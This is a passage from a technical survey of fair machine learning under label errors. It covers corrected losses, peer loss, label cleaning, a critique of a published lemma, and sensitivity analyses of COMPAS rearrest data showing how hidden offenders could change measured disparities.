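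On five standard datasets with four fairness measures each, Jiang and Nachum's method had the smallest violation in 15 of 20 comparisons with other approaches. These scores use the datasets' recorded labels, so they do not show whether the method recovered the true labels. In an experiment that does test this, they changed the labels of a random 20% of training images of handwritten digits to "2" and constrained the classifier to predict "2" 10% of the time, the correct rate. Measured against the true labels, accuracy was 88.2% without a constraint, 94.1% with a constraint enforced through penalties and 96.2% with their method. A model trained on the true labels reached 97.9%. This is a good result, but the researchers knew the true share of 2s, and digits are much easier to classify than loan applicants.

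### Missing at random or missing because of a weak file

Kallus and Zhou show that a fairness constraint applied to incomplete data can leave a disparity or create one, while Blum and Stangl show that it can correct the bias that the missing data causes. The results are compatible because people are missing from the data for different reasons in the two models.

The lender with accurate records refused 50 of group B's 500 qualified people, all with weak files, and equalizing the recorded rates created a real gap of 0.08. If 50 had instead been missing at random, about 40 of them would have had strong files. The best classifier's recorded true positive rate would then have been 360/450 = 0.8, which matches the true rate, and there would have been no gap.

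In Blum and Stangl's model, whether a person is missing or mislabeled depends only on group and true outcome, so the remaining recorded positives in group B are a random sample of its qualified people. On average, any classifier accepts the same share of this sample as of all qualified people in B. When being missing or mislabeled also depends on the person's features, such as the precinct in the stop-and-frisk records, the sample is no longer random and the acceptance rate measured on it can be wrong.

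In practice, labelers rarely overlook qualified people at random, because they would first have to know who is qualified. A hiring manager who sees only résumés will mostly overlook qualified people whose résumés look weak. Random loss is more plausible when the error happens after the outcome is known, as when a lender loses some of the repayment records from a branch that mainly serves group B.

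### The dispute over equal base rates

If the groups' base rates differ, the constraint may no longer recover the best classifier, but in the missed positives case it still delivers equal opportunity. Suppose group B had only 250 strong files and 750 weak ones, so that 200 + 150 = 350 of its members were qualified. The best classifier would have a true positive rate of 0.8 for A and 200/350 = 0.57 for B. Whether accuracy is measured on the biased labels or the correct ones, the most accurate way to equalize the rates would be to reject 29% of A's strong files. The label errors therefore do no harm, but the constraint now lowers the classifier's accuracy instead of raising it.

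Whether base rates are equal is partly a matter of belief, because the relevant quality often can't be observed. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes two worldviews. Under "we're all equal", groups have essentially the same abilities, so any difference in the data comes from biased measurement. Under "what you see is what you get", the data measure ability accurately, so the differences are real. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the same distinction to outcomes. When one group has more recorded reoffending, either the groups reoffend equally often and the police arrest one of them more, or the records are right.

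*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that this choice of worldview also underlies the long-running debate over whether fairness means treating similar individuals alike or treating groups alike. But both worldviews can be wrong at once. Friedler and colleagues point out that biased measurement may widen a real difference between groups.

Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal." The groups may differ today, but decision-makers should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as a poor neighborhood school. The mathematics is the same for both readings, but Blum and Stangl's theorem requires the groups to be equal in fact. If poor schools have left fewer members of B able to do a job, there may be good moral reasons to hire from both groups at the same rate, but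 the equal opportunity constraint will not recover the most accurate classifier.

If the groups actually differ in qualifications, equalizing their outcomes also harms people. Friedler and colleagues note that members of the better-qualified group then receive worse decisions than less qualified members of the other group.

Akpinar and colleagues say that the assumption of equal base rates often fails in practice, and even Blum and Stangl defend it only for particular settings. Whether it holds depends on the outcome being predicted, since the same population may have equal base rates for drug use and unequal ones for loan repayment.

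### Testing whether base rates could be equal

Recorded data can sometimes rule out equal base rates. Suppose that label errors are random within each group and that a qualified person is more likely than an unqualified one to get a "qualified" label. Favier and colleagues prove that a group's base rate must then lie between

1 − (share labeled negative) / (highest share labeled negative for any kind of file)

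and

(share labeled positive) / (highest share labeled positive for any kind of file).

In the missed positives case, 48% of B's strong files have a positive label, so labelers must recognize at least 48% of B's qualified people. Across all of B, 30% have a positive label, so at most 0.3/0.48 = 62.5% of B can be qualified. The full range is 20% to 62.5% for B and 37.5% to 62.5% for A. These ranges overlap, so the two groups could have equal base rates.

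If the ranges of possible base rates do not overlap, either the base rates differ or the errors are not random. Favier and colleagues give an invented example in which every man with a doctorate has a positive label and no man with only a bachelor's degree does. The men's base rate must then be 71%, while the women's must be between 27% and 41%.

Passing the test proves little. If B had only 350 qualified people and every label were correct, its range would be 19% to 44%, which still overlaps A's. The test also requires accurate estimates for the most extreme kinds of file, which may be rare. It cannot detect anything when people are missing at random, because equal base rates are then consistent with any recorded data, as Favier and colleagues show.

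An expert can test directly whether base rates are equal by relabeling a random sample from each group. With 100 people per group and base rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference in base rates is about 14 percentage points, too wide to tell 50% from 40%. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 770 people per group. A developer who can collect that many new labels can also use them to estimate the error rates of the original labels and correct the training directly, without assuming that base rates are equal.

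## Correcting training with estimated label error rates

Estimated label error rates can go into the training itself, which then aims at the true outcomes instead of the recorded ones. If everyone's group is known and the errors are random within each group, the procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate two rates for each group: e, the share of true positives with a negative label, and f, the share of true negatives with a positive label.
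2. Replace the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize, with one that allows for these errors.
3. Rewrite the fairness constraint in terms of true rates.
4. Train the classifier.
5. Check the result on a fresh sample that an expert has carefully relabeled.

The last step requires many labels. If two groups have true positive rates near 0.8 and half of each group is qualified, measuring the gap between those rates to within 5 percentage points requires labels for almost 1,000 people per group.

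### Correcting the loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived a corrected loss for known error rates. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, applied it with separate rates for each group. For any decision, let L₁ be the loss if the person is truly positive and L₀ the loss if the person is truly negative. The corrected loss is

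[(1 − f)L₁ − eL₀] / (1 − e − f) for a person with a positive label, and

[(1 − e)L₀ − fL₁] / (1 − e − f) for a person with a negative label.

These values are wrong for any one person but right on average. A truly positive person gets a positive label with probability 1 − e and a negative one with probability e, so the expected corrected loss is

{(1 − e)[(1 − f)L₁ − eL₀] + e[(1 − e)L₀ − fL₁]} / (1 − e − f).

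The L₀ terms cancel and the L₁ terms add up to (1 − e − f)L₁, which leaves L₁. The same steps give L₀ for a truly negative person. So with enough data, minimizing the corrected loss on the recorded labels is equivalent to minimizing the ordinary loss on the true labels.

In the missed positives case, group B has e = 0.4 and f = 0. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0. For a person labeled "qualified," the corrected loss is −0.67 for accepting and 1.67 for rejecting. For a person labeled "unqualified," the loss doesn't change. Of B's 500 strong files, 240 have a "qualified" label, so the total corrected loss is 260 − 160 = 100 for accepting them all and 400 for rejecting them all, which are the true numbers of mistakes. Without the correction, the totals are 260 and 240, and the model rejects everyone.

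Natarajan and colleagues show that changing the cutoff has the same effect. The developer accepts people whose chance of a positive label is above (1 − e + f)/2. For group B, this lowers the cutoff from 50% to 30%. B's strong files have a 48% chance and its weak ones 12%, so the model again makes the right decisions.

The correction becomes less reliable as e + f approaches 1, where the labels carry no information. Dividing by a small 1 − e − f magnifies the effect of each label, so the developer needs more data to average out the errors.

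### Correcting the constraint

The constraint needs its own correction. For each group, the true positive rate is

(accepted people with a positive label − f × accepted people) / (all people with a positive label − f × all people).

The numerator equals (1 − e − f) times the number of truly positive people the classifier accepts, and the denominator equals (1 − e − f) times the total number of truly positive people, so the factor cancels. This is another form of the relation that Sharma and Deshpande proved. In the lenient labels case, the formula gives the best classifier a rate of (425 − 0.25 × 500)/(625 − 0.25 × 1,000) = 300/375 = 0.8 for group A, which is correct. The rate e does not appear in the formula, which is why the equal opportunity test remains valid when labels miss some positives.

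For the false positive rate, the developer counts negative labels instead of positive ones and uses e in place of f. In the missed positives case, this gives (260 − 0.4 × 500)/(700 − 0.4 × 1,000) = 60/300 = 0.2 for group B, which is again correct. With both corrections, the best classifier satisfies equalized odds in both versions of the running example and has the lowest corrected loss.

### Peer loss

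Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, train a classifier without knowing the error rates. For each person in the training data, they draw two others at random. They take the ordinary loss on the person's own label and subtract the loss from comparing the classifier's decision about the first of the two with the label of the second. The subtraction penalizes a classifier for agreeing with the labels merely because one label is common.

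In the missed positives case, rejecting everyone in group B contradicts 30% of the labels, while the best classifier contradicts 32%. When each decision is compared with a different person's label, the best classifier contradicts 50% of the labels, so its peer loss is 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18. Rejecting everyone still contradicts 30%, so its peer loss is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. The best classifier therefore has the lower peer loss, and the developer can calculate this without knowing that labelers missed 40% of the qualified people.

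With correct labels, its peer loss would have been 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. Liu and Guo prove that random errors multiply every classifier's expected peer loss by the same factor, 1 − e − f, which is 0.6 here. The ranking of classifiers therefore stays the same.

The factors may differ between groups, in which case mistakes about the group with the worse labels count for less. Wang and colleagues divide each group's peer loss by its own factor so that mistakes count equally in every group. The developer then needs to know only the sum e + f for each group, rather than e and f separately.

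Peer loss minimizes the true error rate only when half of the people are truly positive. Otherwise it minimizes the sum of the false negative and false positive rates, which can favor a different classifier. Liu and Guo correct for this by weighting the subtracted term. The right weight depends on the label error rates, but developers can tune it on held-out data, even if those labels contain errors too.

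On German credit records with label error rates of 10% and 30%, peer loss gave 72.7% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for the corrected loss, even though the corrected loss used the true error rates. On a diabetes dataset with 40% errors in both directions, the corrected loss was more accurate, at 68.5% compared with 65.1% for peer loss.

### Tests with known errors

Wang and colleagues took five datasets, treated the original labels as true, and randomly changed labels in the training data. In the Adult income data and the German credit data, they changed 15% of women's positive labels and 45% of their negative ones. For men, they changed 55% and 35%. They used the same rates for white and Black people in data on law students, and rates between 10% and 55% in two datasets on recidivism.

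They then used the reductions approach to train logistic regression models under equalized odds, and tested them on people with unaltered labels. The table shows the largest gap between groups in either the true or the false positive rate, followed by accuracy. The two corrected methods used the true label error rates.

| Dataset | No correction | Corrected loss | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 groups | 8.36%; 76.1% | 1.46%; 81.2% | 1.18%; 77.0% |
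| Arrest, 2 groups | 2.98%; 60.7% | 0.54%; 61.7% | 1.78%; 63.8% |
| Arrest, 4 groups | 12.93%; 53.7% | 0.88%; 65.7% | 1.36%; 60.3% |
| Violent offenses, 4 groups | 7.16%; 52.2% | 4.81%; 53.1% | 2.06%; 55.6% |
| German credit, 2 groups | 2.68%; 70.5% | 11.79%; 68.5% | 0.00%; 70.0% |
| Law students, 2 groups | 2.74%; 90.2% | 0.36%; 90.3% | 0.03%; 90.3% |

The corrected loss did well on every dataset except German credit, where it more than quadrupled the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that this dataset is too small, with only 1,000 people. The error rates they chose make this worse, because men's rates add up to 0.9 and the correction divides by 1 minus their sum, which is 0.1. For a man with a positive label, the corrected losses for rejecting and accepting him differ by 12, compared with 1 for the ordinary losses.

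Peer loss had a gap of zero and 70.0% accuracy on the German credit data, but a model that gives everyone the same answer would match both figures, because 70% of the people belong to one class. In Adult, about 76% of people are in the larger class, so peer loss's 77.0% accuracy was only slightly better than such a model's. The corrected loss has the stronger result on Adult because it cut the gap and also raised accuracy to 81.2%.

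The corrected loss helped less at lower error rates. When Wang and colleagues changed 10% of the women's labels in Adult and none of the men's, the gap was 3.9% without a correction, 5.2% with the corrected loss and 1.4% with peer loss. When they changed 40% of the women's labels, the gap was 5.1% without a correction, 1.1% with the corrected loss and 3.1% with peer loss.

### An error in the published constraint

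The constraint in these tests was not the one given above. Wang and colleagues base theirs on a lemma (Lemma 1) that contradicts their own assumptions about the labels. According to the lemma,

TPR = (1 − e) × recorded TPR + e × recorded FPR.

The proof assumes that among people with the same recorded label, the classifier's decision is unrelated to the true outcome, on the grounds that the classifier learned only from recorded labels. But the classifier decides based on features, which are related to the true outcome. In the lenient labels case, among people in group A labeled "qualified", the best classifier accepts 80% of those who are actually qualified and 20% of those who are not. The lemma requires these shares to be equal.

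Group A has e = 0, so the lemma gives its true positive rate as the recorded 0.68, but the actual rate is 0.8. Even a perfect classifier, which accepted exactly the qualified people in A, would have a recorded rate of 0.8, and the lemma would give 0.8 instead of 1. Random label errors make a classifier look worse at distinguishing qualified from unqualified people than it is, but the lemma adjusts its rates as if the errors made it look better.

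The mistake also affects two theorems. Theorem 2 states that when label error rates are the same in every group, equalized odds on the recorded labels guarantees equal true positive rates. This is true only if base rates are equal too. In the earlier example, labelers get 20% of all labels wrong in groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. Both groups can then have a recorded true positive rate of 0.5 and a recorded false positive rate of 0.3 while their actual true positive rates are 0.57 and 0.73.

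Theorem 3 gives a formula for the gaps that equalized odds leaves:

gap in true positive rates = |recorded TPR − recorded FPR| × |difference in e|,

and the same for false positive rates, with f in place of e. In the missed positives case, equalized odds on the recorded labels gives both groups recorded rates of 0.8 and 0.371. The theorem then predicts a gap of 0.17 in true positive rates and none in false positive rates. In fact there is no gap in true positive rates and a gap of 0.17 in false positive rates.

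The constraints that Wang and colleagues pair with the corrected loss and with peer loss both rely on the lemma, and they do harm in the running example. The ordinary equal opportunity constraint is already correct for missed positives. The lemma gives B's rate as 0.63 instead of 0.8, and the easiest way to satisfy the altered constraint is to lower A's actual rate to 0.63, which creates a gap of 0.17.

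For lenient labels, e is zero in both groups, so the altered constraint is identical to the uncorrected one. Correcting only the loss then widens the gap from 0.075, with no correction, to 0.12. Measured by true errors, lowering B's rate to 0.68 adds 45 mistakes and raising A's adds about 113, so training lowers B's.

Theorem 1 still holds under the correct relation. It concerns two identical groups, one with correct labels and one with equally many errors in both directions. A classifier that ignores group and must have equal recorded true positive rates in both groups has to accept qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they changed 30% of women's labels in the Adult dataset and required equal true positive rates. Although men's labels were all correct, the constraint raised men's false positive rate from 47% to 84% and lowered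 accuracy for men from 80% to 73%.

The test results are also still valid measurements, because the test labels were unaltered. The corrected loss and peer loss do not depend on the lemma and may account for most of the improvement. But the tests changed the loss and the constraint together, so they do not show how much either contributed and are not evidence for the constraint.

Wang and colleagues published the lemma and theorems unchanged in the conference proceedings, and their code page has no correction. Sharma and Deshpande prove the correct relation for the same kind of label errors but don't mention the conflict. *GFLC* (2025), a later paper on correcting labels, describes the method without mentioning a problem.

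### Where the error rates come from

In practice the developer doesn't know the error rates and has to estimate them. Wang and colleagues use confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed in *Confident Learning* and Parikh and colleagues used in their audit. As in that audit, the threshold for each class is the average probability the model gives that class among people labeled as belonging to it. Anyone whose probability reaches the threshold counts as truly belonging to the class, but if they reach both thresholds, they count only toward the more probable class. The developer scales the counts to match the number of people with each label, then calculates the error rates from them.

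For group A in the lenient labels case, the model gives strong files an 85% chance of a "qualified" label and weak files a 40% chance. The thresholds are 71% for "qualified" and 51% for "unqualified," so the method counts every strong file as qualified and every weak one as unqualified. The estimated error rates are e = 75/500 = 0.15 and f = 200/500 = 0.4, but the true rates are 0 and 0.25. For group B, both estimates are 0.2, even though all the labels are correct. The method treats a qualified person's correct label as an error if their file is weak.

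Estimating the error rates requires some assumption of this kind, because many pairs of error rates fit the same recorded labels. Other estimators assume that some kinds of file come only from qualified people and others only from unqualified people. The highest share of positive labels for any kind of file then equals 1 − e, and the lowest equals f. In group A those shares are 85% and 40%, which again gives e = 0.15 and f = 0.4, so two methods can agree on the wrong error rates.

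Wrong estimates can hide a real disparity. Suppose all labels are correct but group B has only 250 strong files, so the best classifier's true positive rate is 0.8 for A and 0.57 for B. Confident learning estimates every error rate at 0.2, which in effect redefines "qualified" as "has a strong file." The corrected formula therefore gives both groups a true positive rate of 1.

Using estimated error rates instead of true ones kept the corrected loss's gap on Adult small, at 1.4%, but lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 76.0%, no better than giving everyone the same answer. On violent offenses, the gap rose from 4.8% to 7.8%, slightly above the gap with no correction. When Wang and colleagues applied the corrections to the original Adult labels, without adding any errors, the gap grew from 0.5% to 3.5% with the corrected loss and 3.8% with peer loss. On the arrest data, it shrank from 4.5% to 2.9%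 with the corrected loss and 1.9% with peer loss. They see this as a possible sign that the arrest labels contain more human bias, but confirming it would require better labels for the same people.

Relabeling a random sample avoids the assumption about files. If the sample includes 100 people from group A, the estimate of f has a margin of error of about 0.12.

Errors of that size can leave B behind A or put it ahead. In the lenient labels case, 80% of A's recorded positives are qualified. A developer who believes the share is 90% calculates A's true positive rate as (0.68 − 0.1 × 0.2)/0.9 = 0.733. Lowering B's rate to match leaves B 6.7 percentage points behind A, compared with 12 points without a correction. A developer who believes the share is 70% gets 0.886, and raising B's rate to match puts B 8.6 points ahead.

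### Errors that depend on features

One pair of error rates per group is not enough when labelers make more errors on some files than on others. Suppose again that they miss 30% of group B's qualified people with strong files and 80% of those with weak ones. A relabeled sample would show the correct average, e = 0.4, but the corrected formulas would give the best classifier true and false positive rates of 0.93 and 0.07 for B instead of the actual 0.8 and 0.2. Using separate error rates for strong and weak files would correct both rates. The 280 recorded positives with strong files represent 280/0.7 = 400 qualified people, and the 20 with weak files represent 20/0.2 = 100, so the true positive rate is 400/500 = 0.8.

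Real files come in far more than two kinds, and no sample can cover them all. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Classification with Instance-dependent Label Noise*, rewrite the loss and the constraint to account for label errors that vary from person to person. They also model label errors together with counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a decision would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. They tested the methods on real datasets, but with artificial label errors.

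*Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2023) uses a small set of people with correct labels. It first trains a model on this set, then predicts how likely everyone else's label is to be right and gives doubtful labels less weight. The paper also tests the method on unrepresentative sets, which could arise if correct labels are easier to get for some groups than for others.

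### Cleaning the labels

Another approach is to find the wrong labels and change them before training. The simplest way is to replace each label with the majority prediction of a set of models. This could make the labels much worse when the errors are missed positives. Models that know people's groups predict "unqualified" for everyone in B, so the cleaning would change the group's 300 correct "qualified" labels to "unqualified".

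Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, compared six label-cleaning methods on nine standard datasets. They used a feature to define the group and gave some of its members positive labels regardless of their true labels. In a second version, they also gave some people outside the group negative labels. They then trained logistic regression on the original, biased and cleaned labels.

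Ordering-based correction restored the most original labels, but it produced models hardly different from those trained on the biased labels. It changes the labels for which a set of models most confidently predicts a different label, and models that have learned a bias will probably predict the labels that express it. A method based on clustering similar people kept disparities lowest but lost a lot of accuracy.

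The best compromise was a hybrid method that clusters similar people and treats a label as reliable if it matches the cluster's label. It then trains two very different models on the reliable labels and changes a doubtful label when both models agree. But the groups in these datasets were arbitrary, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to real prejudice.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also cleaned the test labels with the same method they had used on the training labels. Three of the six methods then made the models look more accurate than they were and, at high error rates, slightly fairer. A developer therefore can't use the same cleaning method to fix the training data and to check the result.

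Later methods build fairness into label cleaning. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) adds it to ordering-based correction, and *GFLC* represents the data as a graph and uses Fair-OBNC as a baseline.

### Changing the inputs instead

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* changes the model's inputs rather than the labels or the loss. It uses only criteria that experts consider relevant to the decision, because inputs that reveal group membership help a model learn the labels' bias.

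The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated those scores as the truth. They then created biased scores by raising men's and lowering women's by an average of up to 2.5 points. The usual approach is to use a general-purpose language model to turn the essays, résumés, transcripts and letters into long lists of numbers called embeddings. Even without gender as an input, a model given these embeddings could tell a random man from a random woman 99.6% of the time. When the bias was largest, almost no women were left among the top fifth of applicants.

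Removing names, pronouns and other signs of gender from the documents only reduced that figure to 81.3%. The researchers instead worked with admissions staff to draw up 396 criteria, such as coursework, work experience and the content of recommendations, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 models score every application on each one. With these scores as inputs, the figure was 61.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

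Bias was measured by changing the apparent gender of an application and comparing the predicted scores. Models using the criteria showed almost none, however biased the training labels were. At every level of label bias, the class these models selected was also the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores. Forcing the embeddings to be uncorrelated with gender did worse, because it pushed the shares of men and women admitted toward their shares of the applicants, even though the women were somewhat better qualified.

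The method needs no error rates, and it uses gender only to check the result. But it cannot remove prejudice that works through the criteria. When the researchers simulated labelers who favored economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men, the quality of the selected class fell as the favoritism grew. Changing an application's apparent gender still did not change its score, so the test for bias did not detect the favoritism.

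## Bounding the disparity when label error rates are unknown

Training with a corrected loss requires label error rates, and sometimes nobody can estimate them. For example, an expert cannot find out which defendants committed crimes that the police never discovered. An analyst can still do a sensitivity analysis, which means assuming some amount of label error and calculating the smallest and largest disparity consistent with the data. Repeating the calculation for larger amounts shows how much error it would take to overturn a finding.

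### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts used them to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica counted scores of 5 and above as high risk and checked whom the police arrested for a new offense within two years. Here the positive outcome is reoffending and the positive decision is a high-risk rating, so a false positive is a person rated high risk who did not reoffend.

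| | White, low risk | White, high risk | Black, low risk | Black, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 1,139 | 349 | 990 | 805 |
| Rearrested | 461 | 505 | 532 | 1,369 |

The recorded false positive rate was 23% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants. The false negative rate, the share of rearrested people whom COMPAS had rated low risk, was 48% for white defendants and 28% for Black defendants. ProPublica saw these differences as bias against Black defendants. Critics replied that precision, the share of people rated high risk who go on to reoffend, was similar in both groups (59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants). They argued that error rates will differ when one group reoffends more, and the police had rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones.

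Both sides measured reoffending by rearrest. Fogliato and colleagues asked how the comparison would change if the police had missed more white offenders than Black ones.

### The table of hidden offenders

To simplify, they first assume that the police never arrest anyone who did not reoffend and that the records of Black defendants are correct. The only wrong labels then belong to hidden offenders, white defendants who reoffended without getting caught. Let α be their share of all white defendants. It is the sum of α₀, for those whom COMPAS rated low risk, and α₁, for those it rated high risk.

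Let pᵢⱼ be the recorded shares of white defendants, where i is 1 for people with a new arrest and j is 1 for people with a high-risk rating. The true shares are

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | p₀₀ − α₀ | p₀₁ − α₁ |
| Reoffended | p₁₀ + α₀ | p₁₁ + α₁ |

Nobody knows how the hidden offenders divide between the two columns. Theorem 3.2 therefore puts them all in one column and then all in the other, which gives the lowest and highest possible values:

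(p₀₁ − α)/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ p₀₁/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

p₁₀/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (p₁₀ + α)/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

recorded precision ≤ true precision ≤ (p₁₁ + α)/(p₀₁ + p₁₁)

These hold as long as neither p₀₀ nor p₀₁ is smaller than α.

Fogliato and colleagues set α at 0.12, the value at which white defendants reoffend as often as Black defendants. In ProPublica's counts, this adds 296 hidden offenders to the 966 recorded among 2,454 white defendants, for a total of 1,262. If COMPAS rated all 296 high risk, the true false negative rate for white defendants is 461/1,262 = 36.5%. If it rated them all low risk, the rate is 757/1,262 = 60.0%. The other two ranges are calculated in the same way.

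| | White, recorded | White, true range when α = 0.12 | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 4.4% to 29.3% | 44.8% |
| False negative rate | 47.7% | 36.5% to 60.0% | 28.0% |
| Precision | 59.1% | 59.1% to 93.8% | 63.0% |

Equal offending rates therefore do not remove the gaps in error rates, however the hidden offenders are split between the two ratings. Fogliato and colleagues find that most splits make the disparities larger than the recorded ones. Of the 297 ways to split the 296 hidden offenders, 227 widen the gap in false positive rates, 155 widen the gap in false negative rates, and none narrows both. The 155 is only a slim majority, and the splits are not equally likely, so these counts are weak evidence of how probable a wider gap is.

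The gap in false negative rates would shrink only if COMPAS had rated a larger share of the offenders the police missed as high risk than of those they caught. Fogliato and colleagues think this unlikely, and the vendor's guide gives their view some support. It says that supervision agencies take more interest in people with medium and high scores, and closer supervision presumably catches more of their offenses.

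### How much error overturns a finding

The false negative rate is higher for white defendants than for Black defendants, no matter how many white defendants reoffended without being arrested. Even if every high-risk white defendant without a new arrest had reoffended, the rate for white defendants would be 461/1,315 = 35%, still above the 28% for Black defendants. Closing the gap in false positive rates would require 710 white defendants with low-risk ratings, 29% of all white defendants, to have reoffended without a new arrest.

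The records of Black defendants may also be wrong. The supplement to the paper shows that the bounds apply to each group separately, so an analyst can calculate a range for each group and compare the ends of the two ranges. With 5% hidden offenders in each group, the gap in false negative rates lies between 8 and 28 percentage points. The gap could be zero once the share passes about 9% in each group.

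It is also not safe to assume that the police miss white offenders more often than Black offenders. Some researchers prefer to use arrests for violent crimes because officers have less discretion over them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Within a state, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for white and Black offenders, but arrest rates for assault and robbery were generally higher for white offenders. Much of this difference arose because police forces made fewer arrests per incident where a larger share of offenders were Black. When the researchers adjusted for the features of each crime, even the direction of the racial difference depended on which crimes they included. A sensitivity analysis for violent offenses should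 therefore allow for hidden offenders in either group.

Far fewer label errors could overturn other findings. COMPAS passes a test of calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that 20 hidden white offenders, all with a score of 8, would make it fail. If at most a tenth of the offenders at any score could be hidden, it would take 30. ProPublica's records may well contain that many errors. The journalists matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. Failing the test would not mean that the miscalibration was serious, though, because the test can detect small differences in a large sample.

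The same method can also cast doubt on an apparent unfairness. Fogliato and colleagues built their own risk score from data on people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006. Judged by rearrest, the score overestimated the risk of white offenders. (One passage has "underestimates," but counting hidden white reoffenders could only remove an overestimate.) Correcting the score would lower white offenders' ratings and widen the racial gap. Yet if 1,001 white offenders, 6.9% of the true total of reoffenders, had reoffended without being rearrested, the score would be calibrated without any correction. A modest difference in the chance of arrest could therefore account for the whole apparent overestimate.

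### Do fairness constraints survive the hidden offenders?

In their supplement, Fogliato and colleagues also tested classifiers trained to be fair on the recorded labels. They compared four ways of rating COMPAS defendants, each of which rated about 30% of them high risk. The COMPAS score with a higher cutoff and a logistic regression had no fairness constraint. The other two were a support vector machine trained to approximate equal opportunity and a logistic regression adjusted with Hardt and colleagues' method.

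The two unconstrained classifiers could not have equal error rates across races under any arrangement of hidden offenders, even if 20% of white defendants were hidden offenders. The two constrained classifiers could have equal rates once that share exceeded 8%. At 12%, the support vector machine came close to equality on all the measures if a third of the hidden offenders had high-risk ratings.

Fogliato and colleagues take this as a sign that fairness constraints still help when labels are wrong. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it shows only that some pattern of label errors would produce equality. For the support vector machine, equality requires hidden offenders to get high-risk ratings about as often as the average defendant. If they resemble the offenders the police caught, a gap remains.

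In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the bias in rearrest data. They argue that fairness constraints on COMPAS do not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters, because accuracy at predicting rearrest is a poor measure of accuracy at predicting crime. But they acknowledge that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. A constraint that lowers accuracy at predicting rearrest may not lower accuracy at predicting reoffending, but nobody can confirm this without such data.

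### Automating the analysis

Deriving bounds by hand takes new algebra for every measure and every kind of error. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, wrote software that does it automatically. The analyst supplies three things:

- a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which
- a limit on the error, such as "at most 5% of labels are wrong"
- any further assumptions, such as "no false arrests"

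The software then searches for the smallest and largest disparity among all probability distributions that fit the data and these conditions. If the search stops early, the bounds are wider than necessary but still valid. The only data required are each person's group, label and decision, so an outside auditor can run the analysis without seeing the features. On COMPAS, the results matched Fogliato and colleagues' formulas at every point the researchers checked.

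The software covers three problems: labels that stand in for the true outcome, people or outcomes missing from the data, and policies that change the outcome. As an example of the last, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes people in that group more likely to default, and the bank's records then show them as worse risks. Fawkes and colleagues looked for these problems in standard fairness datasets that involve a real decision. Every dataset had at least one, and about 60% had all three.

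They then trained logistic regression, naïve Bayes and decision tree models on 14 datasets to satisfy various fairness constraints, and calculated how large the disparity could be at different levels of error. Small amounts of error often made passing a fairness test uninformative. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult income data, the disparity could be as large as mathematically possible when wrong labels and missing people were both present, each limited to 5%.

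In the running example, a few label errors can hide a large disparity. Suppose the labels appear perfect, with 500 qualified people in each group and a true positive rate of 0.8 in both, but up to 100 of the 2,000 labels (5%) may be wrong in either direction. All 100 errors could be the "qualified" labels of the people in group A whom the classifier rejected. Group A's true positive rate would then be 400/400 = 1, while group B's would still be 0.8, a gap of 0.2.

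Demographic parity was the most robust measure in these tests, and equal precision was the most fragile. Equalized odds was more fragile than equality of either error rate alone, because its violation is the larger of the two error-rate gaps. This ranking is not a reason to prefer demographic parity, which is robust to wrong labels only because it doesn't use labels.

Later work extends the approach to other definitions of fairness. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives an algorithm that bounds measures of counterfactual fairness.

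### Using a range to make a decision

In the missed positives case, suppose the developer suspects that labelers overlooked up to 200 of group B's qualified people but doesn't know which ones. The best classifier accepts 240 of B's 300 recorded positives. If it rejects all 200 overlooked people, B's true positive rate is 240/500 = 0.48, and if it accepts them all, the rate is 440/500 = 0.88. Group A's rate is 0.8, so the developer can tell only that the disparity, which is actually zero, lies between −0.08 and 0.32.

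A range that includes zero doesn't rule out a disparity, and the right response depends on which mistake would be worse. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) recommends testing against an allowable disparity chosen in advance rather than against zero. It also distinguishes certifying a violation, where the main danger is a false accusation, from screening for one, where the main danger is missing it. The paper deals with sampling error, but the distinction also applies to label error. With a tolerance of 0.05, a regulator would certify a violation only if the whole range lay above 0.05, while a developer screening its own model would investigate if any part did. Under these rules, the range from −0.08 to 0.32 would justify an investigation but not a penalty.

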